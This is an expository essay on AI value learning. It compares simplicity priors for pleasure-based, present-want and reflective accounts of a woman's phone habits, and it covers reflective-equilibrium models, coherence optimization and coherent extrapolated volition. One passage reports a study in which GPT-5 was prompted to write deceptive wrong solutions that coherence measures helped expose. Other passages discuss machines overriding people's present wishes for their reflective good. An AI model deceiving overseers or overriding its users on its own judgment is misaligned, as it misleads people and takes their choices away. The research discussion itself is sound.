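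| Choices observed | Pleasure | Present wants | Reflective wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 650 | 825 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,800 |
| 4,000 | 3,700 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 9,100 | 7,300 | 7,000 |

Pleasure has the shortest total description length below 1,000 choices. Its total starts 200 bits below that of present wants, but the gap shrinks by 0.2 bits with each choice and closes after $200/0.2 = 1{,}000$ choices. The total for present wants starts 200 bits below that of reflective wants, and this gap shrinks by only 0.05 bits per choice, so it closes after $200/0.05 = 4{,}000$ choices. Beyond that, reflective wants have the shortest total. If the learner records 20 choices a day, it switches from pleasure to present wants after 50 days and to reflective wants after 200 days.

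The switches are abrupt. At 950 choices, pleasure leads present wants by 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. At 1,050, present wants lead by the same odds. A learner that assigns high probability to the pleasure account may therefore favor present wants within a few days.

With these numbers, simplicity favors the cruder accounts only while data are scarce. How long that lasts depends on the accounts' description lengths, which nobody knows. If the reflective account took 1,500 bits instead of 500, it would overtake present wants only after 24,000 choices.

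### When the reflective account predicts no better

Now suppose the reflective account also needs 0.7 bits per choice. After $n$ choices its total is $500 + 0.7n$, and the total for present wants is $300 + 0.7n$. The reflective account still becomes shorter than the pleasure account after 2,000 choices, but it stays 200 bits longer than the account based on present wants, however many choices are observed. After a million choices the totals are 700,500 and 700,300, and the 200-bit difference still means odds of about $10^{60}$ to 1 against the reflective account. A machine that weighed both accounts by their probability would act as if the reflective one were false, even if ignoring it could do enormous harm.

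Grünwald describes how later versions of the minimum description length principle assign one code to a whole family of hypotheses, based on how well the family can fit data. They avoid coding a single hypothesis partly because its code length is so arbitrary. If two families contain exactly the same predictions, their codes for the data have the same length. Such a learner would therefore favor neither present wants nor reflective wants, because the 200-bit handicap comes from the two-part code.

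Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why such ties matter more for preferences than for physics. Its example is Angel General Relativity, a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. Occam's razor favors Einstein's own theory, but the two make the same predictions.

Armstrong calls two sets of preferences "prediction-identical" if they predict the same behavior. A machine that maximizes one set may still act very differently from a machine that maximizes the other. In the second version of the phone example, both accounts predict equally well that the woman will pick up the phone at ten, but only the reflective account could give a machine a reason to keep the phone from her.

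A reply to the post gives the example of a man who drinks a lot of coffee. He may want the coffee, or he may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine would help him cut down. But the same reasoning can go badly wrong if he tries heroin. He would then act like someone who wants heroin, so a machine could infer that he wants it now and that avoiding it is his mistake. Whether treating some behavior as a mistake leads to values that people would endorse depends on which behavior the learner treats that way.

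### Which data separate the accounts

The choices a learner records determine whether the reflective account can make up for its extra length. An average saving of 0.05 bits per choice could mean that the reflective account and the account of present wants agree on about 19 choices in 20, and that the reflective account saves a full bit on the twentieth. It would then take 200 such choices to offset the 200 extra bits. A learner that records every choice needs 4,000 choices to collect them, but a designer who knew where the two accounts disagree could collect them much faster. A learner that records only clicks on the feed might never encounter one.

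Regret is the easiest evidence to find, but it may not be enough on its own to favor the reflective account. The woman complains more on mornings after scrolling, which the reflective account predicts because it ranks sleep above the feed. An account of present wants can predict the same complaints by adding a rule that she likes to complain on such mornings. If that rule takes 40 bits, it still needs fewer bits than the 200 required for the reflective account.

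Self-binding supports the reflective account if the ranking that account already uses also predicts it. At eight in the evening she puts the phone in the lockbox, and at ten she looks for the key. An account of present wants needs a second rule for the hour when she wants the phone out of reach, and perhaps a third for the money she spends on a better box. If the reflective account already covers all of this, five extra rules of 40 bits each would cancel its 200-bit disadvantage. Self-binding is weaker evidence against the pleasure account, which can explain the lockbox as a way to avoid feeling bad in the morning. A better test would be to offer her a way to keep scrolling without the guilt. If she refused, the pleasure account would need an exception.

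Some changes of mind after learning something are also informative. If she stops scrolling after learning that she loses an hour of sleep to it, her beliefs about the feed may have changed while her wants stayed the same. An account of present wants can predict that if its planner includes her beliefs. The reflective account gains an advantage when it predicts in advance a change in what she wants for its own sake, such as coming to care about being less distractible after reading about attention. A learner that adds the new want only after she expresses it doesn't shorten the description of the choice that revealed it.

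Long time spans matter because these events are rare. She may scroll hundreds of times before she deletes the app or decides that her guilt was misplaced. A test of how well a learner predicts her next click gives almost no weight to these decisions, although they are some of the best evidence about what she would endorse.

People's statements about their motives are less reliable. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the other photo. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. The woman's explanations of her evenings could be made up in the same way. Even so, her complaints would save bits in a two-part code if they helped predict what she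 does next, whether or not they were correct.

### Predicting reflection and aiming at it

Even if the reflective account gives the shortest description of the woman's behavior by a wide margin, that doesn't determine what the learner should do for her. The account predicts the scrolling, the regret, the lockbox and what she would say after a week of thinking about it. Its program has one part that produces her urge to use the phone, another that produces her morning judgments and a third that simulates the week of thinking. All three parts improve the predictions, and the program's length doesn't identify any one of them as her values.

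The company behind the feed could use the same program to keep her scrolling. If the program predicts that three bad mornings in a row will make her delete the app, the company can show her less on the third evening. The company would then be using a very accurate model of her reflective preferences to stop her from acting on them.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe research on two systems the brain uses to assign value. The habitual system repeats whatever worked before, even when the situation has changed, while the goal-directed system probably relies on mental representations of outcomes. They suggest that the goal-directed system might contain a consistent utility function that people's behavior obscures because other systems also influence their choices. If so, researchers could try to read the function from the goal-directed system instead of from behavior.

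For the woman, this could mean treating her reaching for the phone as habit and her buying the lockbox as evidence of her values. But planning can serve a craving too. If she walks to a neighbor's house to borrow a phone, she is representing an outcome and working toward it. Muehlhauser and Helm favor the goal-directed system because people might endorse it on reflection if they understood their neurology better. That is a reason to aim at it, but it depends on a view about which wants should count, which the brain research can't establish.

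Researchers often leave the choice unstated. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Even if such a paper shows that a model predicts preferences accurately, that doesn't establish whether an AI should aim to satisfy them.

### The cost of pointing at a process

The reflective account can describe a process of reflection, as Christiano suggested, instead of listing its results. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, then

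$$K(R_{\text{reflective}}) \le K(R_{\text{present}}) + K(\text{procedure}) + c$$

because a program can start from her present preferences, run an idealization procedure on them and return the result. The learner takes the facts she would need to know from its own observations, and $c$ covers the code that joins the pieces. The 500 bits in the example could consist of 300 for her present wants and 200 for the procedure. The inequality only limits how long the reflective account has to be. If reflection discards much of what she wants now, the result could be shorter than her present preferences.

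Two hundred bits is 25 characters of ordinary text. The one-sentence definition of coherent extrapolated volition that Muehlhauser and Helm quote has about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, and a program would also have to define phrases such as "knew more". Suppose a real procedure takes 200,000 bits more than an account of present wants and still saves 0.05 bits per choice. It would need four million choices to make up the difference, which would take more than 500 years for a person who makes 20 a day.

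But if the same procedure works for everybody, the learner has to describe it only once. With 1,000 people, it would need 4,000 choices from each. A learner with many users could therefore favor the reflective account even though a learner with one user never would. This assumes that people reflect in much the same way, because each person who reflects differently would add to the description's length.

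Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, agrees that a simple program could in principle identify a complex goal if given the right complex inputs, but says that nobody had proposed a realistic program of this kind. Any such program would also need a normative assumption, and knowing that the assumption could be short doesn't help a designer find the right one.

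A short description can also take far too long to run. Arbital's *Complexity of value* describes a tiny machine that finds human values by rerunning evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. This would take an unacceptable amount of computing power and cause unacceptable suffering. Even with a milder procedure, if the learner doesn't have enough computing power to simulate the woman's week of thinking, it gets no predictions and so saves no bits on her choices. The learner may do better with a rough list of what she would probably conclude.

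### Are human values complex?

According to Arbital, the claim that human values are complex means that if programmers had to write down an AI's goals in full, without letting it learn anything more from people, any short set of goals would lead to bad results. The claim doesn't apply to indirect solutions such as coherent extrapolated volition, so it can be true even if there is a short way to specify people's values indirectly.

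Arbital starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people value for their own sake, including pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A thought experiment can test whether freedom matters only because it makes people happy. A powerful machine designed only to produce happiness would search for more efficient means than freedom, and might fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems to leave something out, freedom is not just a means to happiness.

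In an imagined conversation, a programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After one correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after another, it proposes a person in a simulated world. The programmer then explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer makes the description of worthwhile happiness longer, because it adds information that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier answers.

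Satisfying momentary wants is no better as a complete goal. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a very powerful machine told to satisfy people's desires might rewire them to want only to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than giving people what they want now, because each person's desires conflict with one another and with other people's.

Arbital adds a counting argument for expecting no short formula. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes have a description of 990 bytes (far fewer, since ten bytes is 80 bits). This would be decisive for a string chosen at random, but human values have causes, and things with causes often have short descriptions that nobody could guess from looking at them. Grünwald's example is π, whose digits look patternless although a short program can print any number of them. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* accepts that simple rules can summarize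 many human choices. Arbital acknowledges that nobody can fully establish the claim without first settling what values are, for instance by defining them through reflective equilibrium.

Arbital suggests that a machine with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of value might achieve none of the value, for example because the missing part required that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. It also warns that the data may never test some of the bytes. In a two-part code, an untested part of a hypothesis adds length without shortening the encoding of the data. If no recorded choice depends on the last 50 bytes, the total description is 400 bits shorter without them, and more data of the same kind won't change that. The woman has always made choices on the assumption that she would be conscious afterward, so a learner could predict all of them without representing that she cares about being conscious.

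Some critics think human values may have much less structure to learn than this suggests. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* uses a formula from early inverse reinforcement learning research to estimate that learning values with about 1,000 independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations. Values with only a few dimensions would need about 200 times fewer. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. Commenters point to language models in which one or a few internal directions seem to control whether the model behaves well across many subjects.

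Another commenter objects that something represented in few dimensions may still need a long description. A language model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number, because interpreting the number requires everything else the model knows. Similarly, a brain's innate reward function could have a short description while the values it produces need a long one, since those values also depend on a lifetime of experience. This objection seems right, because the number of dimensions affects how many examples a learner needs once it has the relevant concepts, whereas description length includes the concepts themselves.

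Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) accepts that human values are too complex to write by hand, but argues that this shows only that machines must learn them. GPT-4 could answer ethical questions reasonably well and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally asked. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying human values was easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had suggested. Language models have become far more capable since then, so the complexity of human values alone is now a weak reason to doubt that a machine can represent them.

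However, Barnett's standard is the judgment of an ordinary person, with coherent extrapolated volition as an aspiration rather than a minimum requirement. A model that meets this standard could predict what most people would say about an evening on the phone. To predict what the woman would conclude after a month of thinking about it, the model would also need a way to extend her judgments beyond those she has already made.

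## Whether reflection makes values simpler

Reflection can lengthen the description of a person's preferences, but it can also shorten it by settling contradictions and replacing special cases with general rules. If it shortens the description enough, a simplicity prior might favor the reflective preferences, contrary to the worry that it would favor cruder targets.

Consistency alone can save a lot of bits. Suppose the woman with the phone has ten ways to spend an evening, and her present preferences consist of a separate choice for each of the 45 pairs. If the choices follow no pattern, recording them takes 45 bits. If reflection makes them consistent, they form one of 3,628,800 possible rankings, which takes about 22 bits to record. For twenty options, the figures are 190 bits and about 61. Real preferences already have some pattern, so the saving would be smaller.

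*Value systematization*, a post on how an AI's values might become coherent, describes a more radical simplification. An agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists now treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The post's clearest example is utilitarianism, whose supporters start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare.

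The comparison with physics is limited, as the post acknowledges. A physicist's simpler theory still has to match the data, whereas someone who simplifies their values has to weigh simplicity against keeping the values they already have, which the post calls conservatism. Utilitarianism leads to many conclusions that most people reject, so it mainly attracts people who care far more about simplicity. People also simplify only some of their values. They often try to make their moral views consistent but rarely feel the need to do so with their taste in food. The woman might want a consistent view of when lying is acceptable and not care whether her taste in videos makes sense.

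### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often describe this kind of reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a term that John Rawls coined for an idea of Nelson Goodman's. A person starts with judgments, looks for principles that account for them, and revises the judgments and principles until they agree. The judgments can be about single cases or general matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

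Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, distinguishes a narrow version of reflective equilibrium, which uses only judgments and principles, from a wide version. The wide version also requires agreement with independently supported background theories, such as findings in psychology. Under the wide version, research on sleep could count against the woman's view that an hour of videos helps her rest.

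Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a computer model of the narrow version. An agent's judgments come from a fixed list of sentences, some of which imply or rule out others. The model scores a set of judgments $C$ and a theory $T$ by

$$Z = \alpha_A\,A(C,T) + \alpha_S\,S(T) + \alpha_F\,F(C,C_0)$$

where $C_0$ is the set of initial judgments and the weights add up to 1. Each of the three scores is 1 minus the square of a penalty.

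- Account, $A$, measures coverage. The penalty counts 1 for each judgment that the theory doesn't imply and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted, divided by the number of sentences.
- Systematicity, $S$, measures simplicity. For a theory with $k$ principles that imply $m$ sentences, the penalty is $(k-1)/m$, so a single principle always gets a perfect score.
- Faithfulness, $F$, measures closeness to the initial judgments. The penalty is the number of those judgments that the agent has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. New judgments cost nothing.

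The program picks the best theory for the current judgments, then the best judgments for that theory, and repeats until nothing changes. The main examples give account a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. They use seven sentences, P, Q and a to e, any of which can serve as a principle. P implies a, b and c and rules out d. Q implies c, d and e and rules out b.

One agent starts with the judgments a, b, c and Q, which are inconsistent because Q rules out b. The best-scoring result drops Q and adopts P, which accounts for a, b and c. This is how reflection should work if it makes values both simpler and better.

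Another agent starts with all five judgments, a to e. They don't contradict one another, but no single principle covers them all. In the simulation, the agent first adopts Q and a as principles and reverses b. It then drops a too, because one principle is simpler than two. By the model's formulas, keeping all five judgments as separate principles scores 0.82, while Q alone scores 0.99. The agent would keep all five only if faithfulness had more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity.

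Beisbart and colleagues regard the final states in their examples as better justified than the initial judgments. That is easy to accept for the agent who started with a contradiction, but less clear for the second agent, who gave up two judgments only because they didn't fit the simplest theory. The model also measures simplicity by counting principles, regardless of how complicated each one is, so a high score doesn't guarantee a short description.

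In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used the same model with somewhat different weights to test how much reflection narrows down an agent's views. One test covered all 2,186 possible sets of initial judgments about seven sentences, for each of 30 randomly generated sets of logical connections. A median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, which is a position with the best possible score and a theory that implies all the agent's judgments and nothing else. The median number of different equilibria was 22. Picking out one of 22 equilibria takes 4.5 bits, compared with 9.8 bits for one of 870 starting points. So reflection simplifies views in this small model, at least for a learner that already knows which positions are equilibria.

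### Simpler values, equally complicated behavior

A machine that learns from behavior has to describe what the woman does, and she acts on her present preferences, including the contradictory ones. Suppose those preferences contain ten exceptions that each take 20 bits to describe, and her reflective preferences contain none. As long as she acts on the exceptions, an account based on her reflective preferences has to treat them as ten mistakes. Encoding these mistakes in the planner takes about as many bits as encoding the exceptions in the reward function.

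The planner needs fewer bits if the mistakes have a common cause. A 60-bit rule that she chooses whatever is within reach might replace all ten exceptions and save 140 bits. But a description of her present preferences could use the same rule, by treating whatever is within reach as what she wants. So simpler reflective preferences don't necessarily make the total description shorter.

The argument for reflective values is stronger if reflection changes her behavior. Once she has dropped the exceptions and started living accordingly, a learner can predict her later choices without including those exceptions. The argument is also stronger for a learner that tries to make her considered judgments fit together instead of predicting every choice.

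### Coherence as description length

Several methods make language models more accurate without anyone supplying new correct answers. In debate, for example, copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods work by making a model's answers to different questions fit together, and connects the result to reflective equilibrium.

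In their theory, a policy $\pi$ gives one answer, $\pi(s)$, to each question $s$. Its coherence is

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n)\mid \pi(s_1),\dots,\pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that an existing model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones. The sum equals the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is only approximately true of real language models, which are sensitive to the order of their examples.

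The paper illustrates this with sauces. Suppose 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent split evenly among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of $\log_2 0.3$, or −1.74, while mustard with ketchup has a coherence of $\log_2 0.175$, or −2.51. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent policy, even though mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries.

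Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can record a policy with coherence $\chi(\pi)$ in $-\chi(\pi)$ bits, rounded up, so the most coherent policy also has the shortest description. This length depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. With a model trained on human writing, a set of views has a short description if people often express those views together, even if a program that produced them from scratch would be very long.

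### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that a short description limits how misleading a test of accuracy can be. Suppose someone tests policies on $N$ randomly chosen questions with known answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy's accuracy on the test is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(\pi)+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its accuracy on all the questions. With 1,000 test questions and $\delta = 0.01$, this margin is about 32 percentage points for a policy that takes 100 bits. For a policy that takes 1,000 bits, it is more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

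The paper's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which model should supply the probabilities. Its learner picks the policy with the highest test accuracy after subtracting the margin above, and the theorem gives a lower limit on that policy's accuracy. The limit is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to the distribution that the true answers come from. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between the two as the average number of extra bits it takes to record the true answers using the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained language model is the best choice available, because it has learned from the largest sample.

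The theorem assumes that the questions have true answers and that the learner knows some of them. It also applies only when $\delta$ is so small that $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is far larger than the typical description length. If a typical policy takes 100 bits to describe, $\log_2(1/\delta)$ might have to be 1,000. The theorem's main penalty, $\sqrt{2\log_2(1/\delta)/N}$, then exceeds 100 percentage points when the learner has fewer than 2,000 known answers. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the most accurate in typical cases. Researchers often maximize coherence without any known answers, and Qiu and colleagues have only a conjecture about why that works.

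### What the experiments measured

In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems and repeatedly revised some answers in light of others. After 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent. On problems that weren't part of this process, accuracy rose from about 30 to 40 percent.

Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong ones meant to be convincing. When a much weaker model judged the solutions directly, it assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. But when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. It is harder to keep a lie consistent across several problems than to make one wrong solution look plausible. However, GPT-5 was explicitly asked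 to deceive, and other kinds of deception may be harder to detect.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models with different training. As the models grew larger, coherence became a better guide to other systems' ratings on the LMArena leaderboard. This trend was strongest for models that were only pretrained and weakest for models trained on human preferences. The researchers interpret this as evidence that preference training separates coherence from accuracy. However, LMArena ratings come from people's votes, so they measure what people like as well as what is true.

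### From accuracy to values

Nobody can check a learner's conclusions about the woman's evenings the way they can check a mathematics answer, because the correct answers would be her reflective preferences, which the learner is trying to find. A designer could treat some of her considered statements as correct answers, but that requires a normative assumption about when she is right about herself.

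The sauce example is already about a preference, and someone who likes mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries hasn't made a mistake. A learner given only how common each combination is would still assign them a preference for mayonnaise on both.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a closely related method on an invented personal taste: any poem that mentions the sun is better than one that doesn't. The researchers asked a Llama model only which poem was better, and it did no better than chance, because nothing led the model to connect the sun with good poetry. An unusual value can therefore be hard to find this way even if its description is short.

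Such methods can also find the wrong pattern. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), researchers asked for labels of factual correctness in a dataset that also had labels for political leaning. Nearly every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. If the woman's statements about her evenings mostly reflected how guilty she felt, a similar method might learn her guilt instead of her considered view.

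In the clearest example of coherence making something worse, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answer 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones. A question about photosynthesis eventually got the answer "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, but they were no longer much use to someone who wanted to learn about photosynthesis. The researchers chose the setup that showed the effect most clearly, and two others showed it less consistently.

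Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model's knowledge rules out most coherent but false views. They also argue that people recognized slavery as wrong because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. But a slaveholder could also have resolved the inconsistency by rejecting universal rights. To explain why that would have been the wrong choice, one needs a reason to trust the belief in rights more than the defense of slavery.

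### When removing an exception is a loss

Suppose the woman thinks she should lock the phone away at ten, with two exceptions. On Mondays she watches videos, because she believes they help her sleep after a stressful day. On Thursdays she keeps the phone on for her sister, who lives abroad and can only call late. Each exception takes 20 bits to describe.

She then learns that she sleeps an hour less on Mondays, and drops that exception. This is a correction, because she made the exception to help her sleep and was wrong about its effect. Dropping the Thursday exception would also save 20 bits, but it would be a loss, because she already knows that the calls with her sister keep her up and thinks they are worth it.

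A simplicity prior can't distinguish the two cases. Beisbart and colleagues' model can't either, because each change gives up one initial judgment and the model doesn't record how strongly she holds it. The researchers say adding weights for the strength of each judgment would be straightforward, but someone would then have to find out how much the calls mean to her. Wide reflective equilibrium handles the Monday exception better, because evidence about sleep counts against the belief behind it.

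*Value systematization* describes how reflection could lead to the Thursday mistake. If an agent merges all but one of its values into a single broad value, the remaining one takes up a disproportionate share of the description of the agent's values, so dropping it would simplify them considerably. If the woman decided that her evenings were for getting enough rest, taking her sister's calls would be the value left over.

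Reflection needs some condition that stops it from simplifying values too much, since a person who wanted nothing would have no contradictions. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. In the formal model, faithfulness helps prevent oversimplification, but it has the smallest weight in the main examples.

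### Many ways to be coherent

The agent that started with judgments a to e could have adopted P instead of Q. It would then have kept a and b, reversed d and dropped e. Both outcomes have the same score, and the program chooses between them at random.

Ties like this are fairly common. In another of Freivogel's tests, 13,621 of 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 23 percent of those led to more than one. Among 2,444 pairs of agents with different starting points and a single equilibrium each, only 27 percent reached the same one. When Freivogel tried every possible starting point, each sentence was part of some equilibrium, and so was its negation.

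Reflection did bring agents closer together. Only 7 percent of pairs started with compatible judgments, but 31 percent of the resulting pairs of equilibria were compatible. Freivogel attributes this to the preference for simple theories, which leaves agents with fewer theories to choose from. *CONVERGENCE AND SHARED REFLECTIVE EQUILIBRIUM*, which uses another model of reflective equilibrium, reports that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria even when every member reaches one.

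According to Brophy, defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people can compare equilibria as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain and how simple they are. A simplicity prior would automate part of this comparison. But if two equilibria fit the woman's judgments equally well, she doesn't seem to have a reason to live by one just because it is shorter to describe.

Sometimes simplicity doesn't favor any option. Suppose that at ten in the evening she prefers the feed to a book, a book to bed, and bed to the feed. Someone could charge her a penny for each switch from bed to the book, to the feed, and back to bed, and she would end up where she started with three pennies less. This is a standard argument for having consistent preferences. But she wanted each switch enough to pay for it, so it isn't obvious that she should see the lost pennies as a reason to change her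 preferences.

Even if she does, the argument doesn't determine which preference to reverse. Reversing any one of the three removes the cycle and puts the feed, the book or bed first, depending on which one she reverses. All three rankings take the same number of bits, and each keeps two of her original preferences. A reason to put bed first would have to come from something else she cares about, such as how she feels at seven in the morning.

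## Philosophical arguments for and against idealized preferences

If simplicity doesn't determine how to resolve the conflicting preferences of the woman with the phone, a designer who wants a machine to follow her reflective preferences has to specify another way to resolve them. The best-known attempt is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which begins with a man named Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but a friend knows it is in box B.

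Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks a friend for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. The friend, who does know, could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him box B or quietly move the diamond to box A. Giving him the empty box because he asked for it doesn't seem like help. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

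Fred would have to change much more to answer other questions. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him what the code of a powerful AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer, and different educations might lead him to different answers. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. Even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he wouldn't want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

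A machine needs a procedure to get from Fred as he is to Fred's volition, but calling the procedure's output his volition doesn't guarantee that it is. Yudkowsky points out that someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, interpret the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

### What the definition asks for

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should start from what humanity as a whole would want under certain conditions.

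- "Knew more" corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's guess about the boxes.
- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people reject in themselves. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but the real cause is hatred, which Fred thinks never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so it isn't part of his volition.
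- "Had grown up farther together" means that the procedure should model people influencing one another, instead of each person reflecting alone in a padded cell.
- "Converges rather than diverges" tells the machine to leave options open where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet.
- "Cohere rather than interfere" tells it to look for agreement, taking account of how strong and clear each person's wishes are. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.
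- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves out any desires that people wouldn't want the procedure to count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Under the first phrase, the woman would know how much sleep she loses to the feed. Under the third, she might no longer feel drawn to the phone or might no longer feel guilty about it, depending on which feeling she would rather be without.

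Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable. Spread is unpredictability, and it is large if the woman could equally well conclude that scrolling is harmless or that it is a waste of her life. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she complains both on evenings with her phone and on evenings without it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her present self. She would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once she heard the explanation, would need a long education before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

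All three should weaken a distant self's power to demand something much faster than they weaken its power to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason anyone can now understand. That may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

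A veto can be hard to distinguish from a command. Stopping the woman from scrolling tonight is a veto, but stopping her every night amounts to telling her how to live. Yudkowsky's rule partly addresses this by requiring more agreement for actions that exclude more of the future, so preventing one narrow outcome requires less agreement than steering people toward a narrow outcome.

But Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule in a passage he added to the essay a few days later, writing that requiring so much agreement could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. The machine might therefore start without the rules about influence, which might instead be part of a world that people chose later.

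### Overriding people for their own good

A machine that acts on what a person would want on reflection may act against what she wants now. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's preferences and too eager to interfere. But if a genie warns Fred that his wish is deadly and then grants it because he insists, he argues, giving Fred the genie was hardly better than shooting him.

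Several features of the proposal limit how far the machine would interfere. The extrapolation gives some weight to people's immediate decisions, and direct voting would take over as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. In the world Yudkowsky would like to see, the machine would set a few background rules that everyone could learn, and wouldn't manage individual lives. It would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match its conclusions. Before it started, a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers could also refuse to start the machine, but they couldn't steer it toward the results they liked.

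These limits make it unlikely that such a machine would confiscate the woman's phone, but they don't rule out coercion on a larger scale. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 percent of people wanted the same things after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. When a reader objected, Yudkowsky replied that writing a bill of rights into the starting procedure would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

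That relies heavily on the Last Judge, whose own views might be the problem. Yudkowsky compares the judge to an American in 1800 who gets to see the year 2000. He suggests that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A veto meant to block bad futures can also block a better one because it offends people's prejudices.

### Theories of informed desire

Philosophers had long been developing similar ideas. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would be bad for her. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple might have no desire for it now but love it once they tried it.

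Full-information accounts of well-being try to handle both cases. They hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they fully understood their options, including what it would be like to live with each one. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better judge of two pleasures is someone acquainted with both. Modern versions appear in Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Railton wanted to avoid an account on which something could be good for a person without appealing to them at all.

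The general view behind these accounts is idealizing subjectivism:

> Something is good for a person if and only if, and because, that person would favor it after undergoing a certain idealization procedure.

The words "and because" are essential, since a subjectivist holds that people's informed attitudes make friendship good for them. If informed people instead favored friendship because they had noticed that it was good anyway, their attitudes would only track its value, as a thermometer tracks the temperature.

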